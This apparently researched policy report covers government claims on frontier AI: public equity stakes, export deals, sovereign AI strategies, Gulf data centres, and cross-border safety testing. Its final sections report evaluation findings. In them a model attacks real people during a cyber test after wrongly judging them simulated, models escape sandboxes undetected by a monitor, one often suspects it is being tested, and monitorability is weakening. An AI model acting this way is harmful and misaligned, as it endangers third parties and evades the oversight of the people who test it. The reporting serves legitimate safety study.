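For a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI to pay every American $1,000 a year, the company would have to distribute $6.8 trillion a year, more than a fifth of US GDP. A stake of this size is mostly symbolic unless OpenAI becomes much larger or other companies give shares too.

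### Trump's remarks and the November elections

On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so that the public "essentially becomes a partner". *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that he was still exploring the idea on 22 June. In February 2025 he had ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but none exists, and an executive order cannot create one, as Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

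By early December 2026, neither OpenAI's talks nor Trump's plans had led to a reported stake in a frontier developer. Sanders's bill went to committee on the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no later step. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects of a new version, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The party is also divided over government stakes in companies generally. In *Democrats debate taking a page from Trump's economic playbook* (Harder, 2026), Jennifer Granholm, President Biden's energy secretary, said the government might take "a little bit of an ownership slice" for reasons of security or competitiveness. That would be far less than a half stake. Representative Sean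 Casten called buying stakes in public companies "so, so, so dangerous".

### Intel's shares and Nvidia's Chinese sales

The government had already agreed, on 22 August 2025, to take 9.9 per cent of the American chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel was due most of this money anyway as grants under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and the rest came from a related defence programme. The Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees, and lawyers disagreed about whether officials could ask for shares in return. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

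Casten doubts that a future president could sell the shares without crashing Intel's stock price. By November 2026 the administration had announced more than $30 billion of investments in nearly 50 deals, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures cited by Harder. In most of these deals the government provides money the company can use, whereas under the Sanders bill it would pay nothing.

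In August 2025 Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling H20 chips to China, in return for export licences. The deal was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. In December he said the government would take 25 per cent of sales of a more powerful chip, the H200.

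The following month the administration found a way to collect much the same money without formally taxing an export. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China would first pass through the United States for testing, where they would incur a 25 per cent import tariff. The tariff rests on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds.

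### What oil states take, and when

Governments usually share in oil income through royalties and taxes as well as ownership. A *royalty* is a percentage of the value of the oil produced, and a company owes it even when it loses money. A *windfall tax* applies when prices or profits are unusually high. The United States introduced one in 1980, on the difference between the selling price of oil and a base price, and repealed it in 1988 after prices collapsed. A government that owns shares gets paid only when the company distributes profits or someone buys the shares.

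Nvidia's payment resembles a royalty because it does not depend on profit. Sanders compares his proposed fund with those of Norway and Alaska, but DeHaven notes that those two funds invest revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

Oil funds such as Norway's also spread their risk. Norway set up its fund in 1990, and it now holds more than $2 trillion in thousands of companies worldwide, or over $390,000 for each citizen, according to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. One purpose is to make Norway less dependent on oil. Sanders's fund, by contrast, would hold shares only in AI companies, which would tie household income more closely to AI. Alaska's dividend already varies widely, from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill.

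One advantage of Sanders's approach is that the US government would get the shares for free, at the private shareholders' expense. Because the government runs a deficit, it would have to borrow to buy them.

### Is there any rent to claim?

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported. A tax on profits would have raised nothing. A 5 per cent royalty on revenue would have raised $850 million but increased the loss to about $1.4 billion.

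One quarter's loss is not conclusive, since Anthropic had made an operating profit in the previous quarter. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so profits could return when those end. OpenAI and xAI were further from making money. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, as Lichtenberg reports. Google is very profitable, but mostly from advertising.

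Nvidia earns very large profits from selling AI chips, so it captures some of the rent that AI developers might otherwise have earned. The US government has already claimed part of Nvidia's revenue from China.

Investors value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion because they expect large profits later. A government that takes shares can claim part of that value years before there is any profit to tax. Sanders, Trump and OpenAI all proposed public stakes while most frontier developers were losing money, which counts against the earlier prediction that windfall claims would increase as profits became visible, although Anthropic was then heading for its first profitable quarter. Sanders said he wanted the stock because he thought it far more valuable than the profits, so high share prices may attract claims much as high oil prices do.

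### Would a part-owner regulate less?

The government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and DeHaven doubts that it could remain neutral if it also owned part of them. A safety rule that delayed profitable models could cut AI share prices by 10 per cent, and voters would notice because the annual payment in Sanders's plan would then fall by about $100 a person.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggests putting the government's shares in a separate fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and limiting or suspending their voting rights. Companies would get no exemption from competition, liability or safety law. In Norway's oil industry, one state body similarly manages the government's share of the fields while another regulates safety.

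These arrangements would make it harder for officials to interfere in a company, but the government would still gain when the company's profits rose. It already gains in this way through the 21 per cent federal tax on corporate profits, which is something like a non-voting share in every profitable company. Adding a 5 per cent stake would not change the government's incentives much, but adding a 50 per cent stake could.

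Sanders would reject non-voting shares because he wants the public to be able to stop harmful developments. His commission could in principle make companies more cautious than regulators do, since its directors may put safety ahead of profit. But a president with allies on the commission could use the same votes for other purposes, such as pressing Anthropic to drop the restrictions it had defended against the Pentagon. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion".

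The American Action Forum raises a different concern, that government directors with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies and could lead those companies to act together. The bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but this ban would be hard to enforce.

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026), Wilkins and Tucker argue that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. That is plausible where citizens have a real say, but a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI would give them very little.

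### Shares as protection

A company may offer shares to avoid punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Kalash calls a small public stake "political insurance", which could cost less than either. Suppose OpenAI's managers thought a break-up would destroy half the company's value. Giving away 5 per cent of the shares would then pay for itself if it made a break-up about 10 percentage points less likely.

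Oil companies made similar bargains. Aramco agreed to share its profits equally with Saudi Arabia more than two decades before the Saudi government took its first stake in the company, in 1973. A stake could therefore be a sensible settlement or a bribe, depending on what the government gives in return. If officials drop a justified investigation in exchange for shares, the public may lose more than the shares are worth.

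The protection may not last, either, because a president who accepts 5 per cent cannot stop a successor from asking for 20. The governments of oil-producing states likewise could not bind themselves to leave foreign companies alone. If Congress set the stake by law, companies would be better protected, though a later Congress could change the law.

### Everyone else and the Windfall Clause

Sanders argues that AI draws on the knowledge of humanity, so its wealth "must benefit humanity". Yet his fund would pay only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity. Norway can defend keeping its oil money at home because the oil was in Norwegian territory, but a claim based on everybody's writing isn't limited to one country. Sanders could say that Congress can tax only companies within its reach and answers to American voters. That explains why the bill is national, but it doesn't justify excluding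 Kenyan or Brazilian writers whose work is in the training data.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a way to share the money more widely. Under their *Windfall Clause*, an AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits for the benefit of humanity. Their illustrative scale measured profits against the output of the whole world:

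| Part of annual profits, as a share of world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, so payments would start at profits of $120 billion. A company that made $200 billion would give away $0.8 billion, and one that made $2 trillion would give away about $171 billion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has $120 billion in revenue, let alone profit, so neither would owe anything today.

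Signing the promise is unlikely to cost a company much, because most companies will never reach the high threshold. The researchers also expected the promise to bring goodwill from the public and from governments that might otherwise seize the profits. Agreeing to share money is also easier before anyone has it.

However, the clause would bind the company but not its home state. A government that regarded frontier models as national assets could tax the profits first, or object to sending the money abroad. If the United States owned half of a company, it would in effect bear half the cost of every donation.

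No frontier developer appears to have signed such a clause. OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019, when it capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, whose stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 per cent of the company. The foundation can spend its money in any country, but it has no duty to pay anyone in particular. The companies' more recent proposals are mostly national. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund would be for citizens, and Sanders quotes Anthropic as suggesting "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." People in other countries would then share in the profits only if their own governments could obtain stakes.

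## What states without frontier models claim

A country that only buys access to American models has no frontier developer to nationalise or frontier weights to keep at home. When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, foreign governments responded partly by asking Washington to restore access and partly by spending money to need it less. They behaved more like the oil importers that founded the International Energy Agency than like the oil producers.

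### Reactions to the June order

The European Commission objected more to the discrimination in the US export controls than to the controls themselves. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology sovereignty, wrote the next day that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (AFP, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). President Macron of France thought it good that American officials saw the danger in frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026).

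Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed nobody but said the mistake would be to accept the situation and not diversify, according to Gillies and Ma's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). In Germany, the president of the digital industry association Bitkom complained that Europe depended on American goodwill for the strongest models, APA's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) reports.

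The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order and discussed a scheme to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). That was probably the best argument a customer had, because it appealed to American companies' interest in sales.

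No general scheme appears to have followed. Commerce withdrew the order instead, and Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) notes that the department can restrict access again. At the time, the EU was still negotiating with Anthropic over Mythos.

The order mostly gave governments a better argument for things they already wanted to do, and its effect on spending is easy to overstate. The EU had presented its technology sovereignty package, which would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, earlier in June. A week after the order, the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, but it had launched that contest in February, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). In July, Germany's innovation agency,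 SPRIND (2026), picked ten teams for a €125 million contest to create European rivals to the leading developers, which was also under way before June. Macron promised more funding for French AI, but no figure was reported.

Customer states can in principle make a windfall claim too, by taxing a foreign developer's local sales. France has taxed some of large companies' digital revenue at 3 per cent since 2019. The tax covers advertising and online platforms rather than AI subscriptions. The United States has threatened tariffs over it.

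### Three routes to "sovereign AI"

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for anything from a locally owned data centre to a model trained from scratch. They all want to keep using AI on terms that no foreign company or government can change on its own. They can build a national model, host someone else's open-weight model, or bargain for access to a closed one.

Mistral, a private company in Paris, has gone further with the first route than anyone else in Europe. Its Large 4 has a trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion at a time. Mistral trained it over about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). That is about 5.8 million chip-hours, which at an assumed $4 each would have cost about $23 million, not counting staff, data,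 earlier experiments or failed runs.

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October, after three more weeks of training (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding, which is a narrower claim than saying it matches the best closed models. Mistral trained the model on American chips, so the company would still need the US government's tolerance to train a much larger successor.

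Singapore took the second route with Sea-Lion v4, its adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen. This saved Singapore the cost of the original training and let it concentrate on South-East Asian languages. Yew and colleagues note that Sea-Lion models have reportedly outperformed leading companies' models in Indonesian languages. A country can also run an open model such as Kimi K3 without adapting it, though serving a whole civil service would require many large servers and people to run them.

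The EU has tried the third route, bargaining for access. In May 2026, OpenAI agreed to give European partners access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, while most governments still had no access to Anthropic's more powerful Mythos, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. Bargaining costs a customer far less than building a model and can get it a better one. But OpenAI could not guarantee that access, because the American government can overrule it, as Anthropic's customers found out a month later.

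### Data centres in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates became a host state through a more formal bargain. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology group chaired by the country's national security adviser, was to build the campus, and American companies were to operate its data centres. The first large project, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 agreed to build and OpenAI and Oracle agreed to operate.

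In return, the UAE accepted American export controls and limits on working with China, according to the Tony Blair Institute paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026). The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those at home. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. The detailed licence terms are not public.

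American companies send model weights to the Gulf. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it was using its chips in the UAE to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, which means loading the weights there. But the agreements announced in 2025 gave the Emirati side no right to a copy of the weights, so an official who wanted one would have to take it from the operator.

| Asset | Who controls it | What the host would gain by seizing it |
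|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power supply | Mostly Emirati companies | Little, because it has them already |
| Chips | G42 or an American operator, under US licence | Working computers, with no legal way to replace them |
| Weights | The American developer or cloud company | Perhaps one copy, if the operator does not delete it first |
| The next model | The developer, in the United States | Nothing |

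American export law also still applies to a chip after it is sold. Moving a controlled chip to a new user inside the same country can require a licence, so a government that took over an American operator's servers would probably break US rules just by switching them on. It could ignore the rules, but Nvidia could not legally send it any more chips.

Taxing the data centres would be easier. The UAE has a 9 per cent corporate tax, which it tops up to 15 per cent for large multinationals. It could also charge the data centres more for electricity, an option that has no obvious equivalent in an oil concession. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would bring in about $88 million a year.

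### Whose bargain obsolesces?

These agreements resemble oil concessions in that foreign firms bring technology to a Gulf state and receive privileges there, but here the host has spent most of the money that cannot be recovered. G42 builds data halls, cooling systems and power connections that are of little use without advanced chips. The American partners bring chips that lose value quickly and weights that they can delete from California. Vernon's theory predicts that a host gains power when foreign firms have made investments they cannot recover, so it gives less reason to expect the UAE to gain power from these agreements.

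Suppose a shipment of chips costs $1 billion and loses 30 per cent of its value each year. A government that seized it after three years would get chips worth $343 million and would receive no replacements. Each new shipment also needs a licence, which gives Washington the protection that oil companies sought by investing gradually.

The June order made no exception for countries that had invested alongside American companies, which showed how the bargain could work against a host country. Omran Sharaf, a UAE assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help design such controls "rather than having something that gets imposed", the kind of complaint oil companies used to make about their host countries.

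The UAE still has some power. Developers are short of electricity and computing capacity, and one that relied on Abu Dhabi for much of its computing could not leave quickly. Officials could also stop chip shipments at the border. The state also has money, some of which MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put into OpenAI. This gives the UAE an interest in the profits without seizing anything, but no control of the weights.

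Vernon's pattern could still appear if the Gulf sites became hard to replace, but so far the host is more exposed than one would expect from the comparison with oil.

### Access, ownership or leverage

Advice to governments in this position differs mainly over how reliable the United States will be. Song and colleagues think most countries should put access to the best foreign models first. The United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and only 32 countries have any AI data centres. In their view, a country that refuses these models to stay independent ends up weaker than one that uses them. They recommend that countries deal with several suppliers, keep their systems compatible with more than one model, and maintain some computing capacity for essential services such as health care.

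The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud services to governments, so it isn't a disinterested adviser. Its argument about cost is still strong, but the June order undermined its hope of "predictable" access. No contract with Anthropic could have guaranteed such access, and a customer that had diversified between two American developers would have found OpenAI's next model restricted two weeks later. The advice to keep a fallback looks stronger since the order.

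Rohozinski makes the case for ownership in *Sovereignty by Download*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI: "Hosting is not owning. Renting is not building." His examples include Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model that Switzerland trained on its national supercomputer and released in September 2025, and the €109 billion for AI that France announced in February 2025. The French example weakens his point because much of the money was private or foreign, including between €30 billion and €50 billion pledged by the UAE. Apertus is a better example of ownership, but it is far smaller than Large 4, and a government that owned it would still want a stronger model for cyber defence.

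In an interview with Tom Reed recorded a week after the order, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimated that real independence would require a group of allied democracies to spend about $500 billion over four years on building a competitive frontier model. Each six months of delay, he estimated, would add roughly $100 billion. The group would need about 3 million Blackwell-generation chips, 750 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. Germany's €125 million contest amounts to less than a three-thousandth of the $500 billion.

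Leicht thinks these countries could afford the project but probably won't pursue it. Finance ministries would see no business case, and Washington could block access to the chips. It could also cut off the American coding agents that researchers now rely on, or retaliate in an unrelated area, such as by withholding intelligence from Ukraine. He calls his figures educated guesses, but even a project at a quarter of the price would face the same threats.

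He therefore prefers that countries gain leverage by supplying something that American AI companies need and cannot easily get elsewhere, as European, Japanese and South Korean manufacturers already do. ASML, a Dutch company, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. This strategy is consistent with China's experience with rare earths and Indonesia's with nickel.

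Using the leverage is harder. ASML's machines contain American components, so Washington has leverage over them too, and a halt in deliveries would hurt chip buyers everywhere, including in Europe. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and minerals, in late June, while the order was still in force. That was early if they meant to trade their supplies for access to models.

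Of the three, only leverage gives Washington a reason to keep its word, but few countries have a company like ASML. Most other countries can afford only access with a fallback, and they will have to accept that someone else may cut them off from the better model.

### Sovereignty as a product

Companies have noticed the demand. They now sell "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models, and Yew and colleagues argue that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means. They use an older classification that separates four meanings of the word:

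- control over what crosses a country's borders, including data
- effective authority inside the country
- freedom from outside authority
- recognition by other states

A company can store customers' data in local buildings and still hold the power to change or withdraw the service. The buyer then has sovereignty over where its data is kept but not over the service itself, and sellers have little reason to dwell on the difference in their sales material.

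The oil concessions left governments formally independent but with little control over their oil. The researchers see a risk that buyers of sovereign AI will accept the same arrangement. They recommend measuring how much technology a supplier actually transfers and tracing the data it takes in exchange.

They argue from history and do not compare countries that bought such products with countries that did not. The June order supplies some of the missing evidence. A European bank that kept all its data in Frankfurt would have lost access to Fable 5 along with everybody else. Local storage protects a customer against some risks, such as a breach of data protection law, but not against an order to the developer.

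Governments may know that someone abroad could switch off a local data centre and still buy one, because it brings jobs, faster service and some legal control. That is fair, as long as ministers don't tell voters otherwise.

### Can open weights defeat a transfer ban?

For a customer state, a downloaded open-weight model works somewhat like an emergency oil stock, except that it becomes outdated rather than being used up.

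How quickly that matters depends on the task. Epoch AI's average gap of four months between the best open and closed models dates from the first half of 2026. Moonshot and Mistral have since released stronger open models, but closed models have improved too, and the best open ones were still months behind at the end of the year. A tax office that uses a model to summarise letters would hardly notice the gap, but a power company might if attackers had a newer model than its defenders.

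Leicht is unsure how much a short lead matters elsewhere. If a laboratory finds a new material three months early but a factory takes two years to produce it, the lead matters little. But if AI also speeds up manufacturing and testing, each early discovery helps produce the next, and the lead keeps growing.

Open weights would also be less reliable under a long ban than they were in June. Most of the best ones are Chinese, and Beijing could end its automatic approval of open releases. Chinese developers make some of their progress by distilling American models, so an American ban that cut off access everywhere might also slow progress on open models. A fallback helps only if someone has installed it, tested it and connected it to the systems that need it before the ban begins. Few customers could have done that in the eighteen days Fable 5 was offline.

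The greater protection may be indirect. Rohozinski argues that whenever Washington tightens its chip controls, it strengthens the case for DeepSeek, and a ban on access to models should have a similar effect. The United States would lose customers to China and Mistral, some of them permanently, so it has a reason to keep bans short or exempt its allies. It has less reason to do so when a model has dangerous capabilities that no open model yet has, which is also when its allies would most want access.

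## Shared evaluations of frontier models across borders

A government that cannot build a frontier model can still ask to test one, ideally before the developer releases it. Britain has gone furthest in doing so. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government but cannot require developers to hand over models. In about two years it studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The most capable models are American, so AISI depends on what American developers will share and what the US government will let them share.

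### What an outside tester needs

The simplest arrangement is ordinary API access. A tester with an account can see what the product does for customers and try to get past its safeguards. But the results are hard to interpret. If the model fails to write a cyberattack, it may lack the skill, or a filter may have stopped it.

To tell these apart, a tester needs a version of the model without safeguards. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off developers' filters for dangerous cyber requests. It can then measure what the model could do for an attacker who bypassed the filters or stole the weights.

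Testers also want to read the model's reasoning, the working it writes out before it answers or acts. Developers often show customers only a summary, partly because the full text would help a rival distil the model. An incident in July 2026 shows why the full text is useful. During one of AISI's cyber tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, by tampering with software they might use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on grounds that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated, which testers could not have learned from its actions alone. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

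Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular text, so they change with each request, while the weights stay the same. Researchers can, for example, look for a pattern that appears when the model identifies a prompt as a likely test, then suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse.

A tester with the weights can do all of this on its own computers, without the developer watching. It can also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or repeat a test years after the developer has retired the model. But testers may need the weights less often than this suggests. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that developers could let auditors study a model's internals on the developers' machines.

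The June 2026 order restricted who could use the models, so a similar order would block foreign testers at all of these levels. A British tester would have needed a licence even for an ordinary Fable 5 account. A ban on exporting weights, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, would not affect most testing.

| Access | What it reveals | Would a ban on exporting weights block it? |
|---|---|---|
| API | What the product does, and how well its safeguards hold | No |
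| Safeguards removed | What the model could do for a determined attacker | No |
| Full reasoning | How the model reached an action, and whether it suspected a test | No |
| Activations | Signs of things the model does not write down | Unclear |
| Weights | All of the above, plus the effects of retraining | Yes, unless the developer has published them |

Activations are a borderline case because they could reveal more about a model's weights than its outputs do. Outputs alone were enough for Nicholas Carlini and colleagues to recover the final layer of two older OpenAI models through the public API in 2024.

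### Agreements without legal force

AISI's access to models depends on developers' goodwill. At Britain's AI summit in November 2023, leading developers promised to let governments test their models. Anthropic and OpenAI signed broader memoranda of understanding with the British government in 2025, and AISI has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. These are statements of intent that Britain could not enforce in court.

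Britain also agreed with the American institute in April 2024 to develop tests together and exchange staff. That autumn the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best model they compared it with solved 35 per cent.

The American institute is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs export controls. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026 the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

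### Did the June order cut Britain off?

Neither AISI nor Anthropic appears to have said publicly whether the institute lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The order's terms covered AISI's non-American staff. They also covered cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, asked the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of that (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that the most advanced AI had been "cut off for everyone in Britain", but did not mention AISI (Ingham, 2026, *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump*). The institute is a testing partner, not an ordinary customer,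 so it may have been quietly exempted, but it more likely lost access along with everyone else.

If so, the gap was short. By 28 July, four weeks after Commerce lifted the order, AISI was testing Mythos 5 with its filters off. But the gap came while Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of the reported fault in Fable 5's safeguards, which an experienced third party could have assessed.

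### "Because they're American companies"

A clearer exclusion came on 1 September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but not to AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no reason. The British government replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just the week before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

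A reason emerged later that month, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first. The official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and described it as standing policy for all new frontier models.

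The security reason is sensible, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever gets it first, and a government would want to repair its own systems before others start looking for flaws in them. The official's other reason is closer to a claim of ownership. On this view, the developer's nationality is enough to entitle the home state to access first, much as oil states once based their claims on the location of a field.

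On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the White House had commented when Reuters followed up. AISI's later results support the Telegraph's report, because they include tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's next Mythos model.

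| Model | Released in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Apparently |
| GPT-6 Astra | About the start of September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Yes |

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the three models of 22 September as the ones affected by the White House request. Once the companies put them on general sale, AISI could presumably use them like any other customer. But it had lost the chance to warn anyone before launch, and perhaps access to the versions without safeguards.

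### What AISI found in Mythos 5.2

The results AISI published on 2 December show how much a tester gains from privileged access. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is about monitors, AI systems that watch another AI system at work and try to stop it before it does harm. The Chinese news site ifeng adds, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), that Mythos 5.2 was tested in a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

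In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. A monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try, it escaped undetected 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It therefore escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs in that sandbox. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

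The researchers had told the model to escape, so this experiment measured its ability to do so, not how often Mythos 5.2 would try on its own. AISI also tested the model's behaviour, but a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of these tests, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

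AISI also tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

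If models write down less of their reasoning, foreign testers will learn less from reading it and will need access to activations or weights more often. A home state has the most reason to restrict those levels of access.

### The international network

Several countries have tried to share the work of evaluating frontier models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of an agreement at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. Its initial members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

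The word "safety" has since become unpopular. Britain dropped it from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States followed in June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a partner, which appears to be a new name for CAISI.

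The network's first three joint exercises were mostly about how to test, so that institutes in different countries could compare their results.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta | General knowledge, invented answers, use of several languages | Mainly how to run the same test in the same way |
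| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, both open-weight | Safeguards in ten languages, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts | Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and people still had to check the automated grading |
| July 2025 | A mixture of open and closed models | Agents' handling of private data, fraud and cyber tasks | Mainly which settings can change an agent's score |

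Open-weight models suit shared evaluations because testers don't need permission from the developer or its government. An institute in Nairobi can run the same weights as one in Tokyo. But governments learn little from these evaluations about the models they worry about most.

Open models give a partial view of the frontier. AISI found that China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An institute without access to American models could study similar abilities in open Chinese models, but its warning would come months after the closed models came into use.

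The United States helped lead the 2024 exercise. The network's report on the agent tests, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), does not list the United States among the participants, although CAISI has continued to work directly with AISI. China was not among the network's founders, but it has its own body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the institutes.

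Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". According to The Next Web's summary, he argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The return of access in October counts against the strongest version of this view, but much could change within two years.

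### How state claims could damage testing

Even a transfer ban that allows licences can leave a tester too little time. Under the June executive order, developers would give the US government a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Suppose a developer plans to launch 30 days after finishing a model. AISI would have 10 days before launch if American officials used 20, and none if they used all 30, even though nobody had refused it anything. Developers are also losing control of who counts as a partner. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC reported that the government now approves the lists of organisations that get early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cyber models, though the White House calls participation voluntary.

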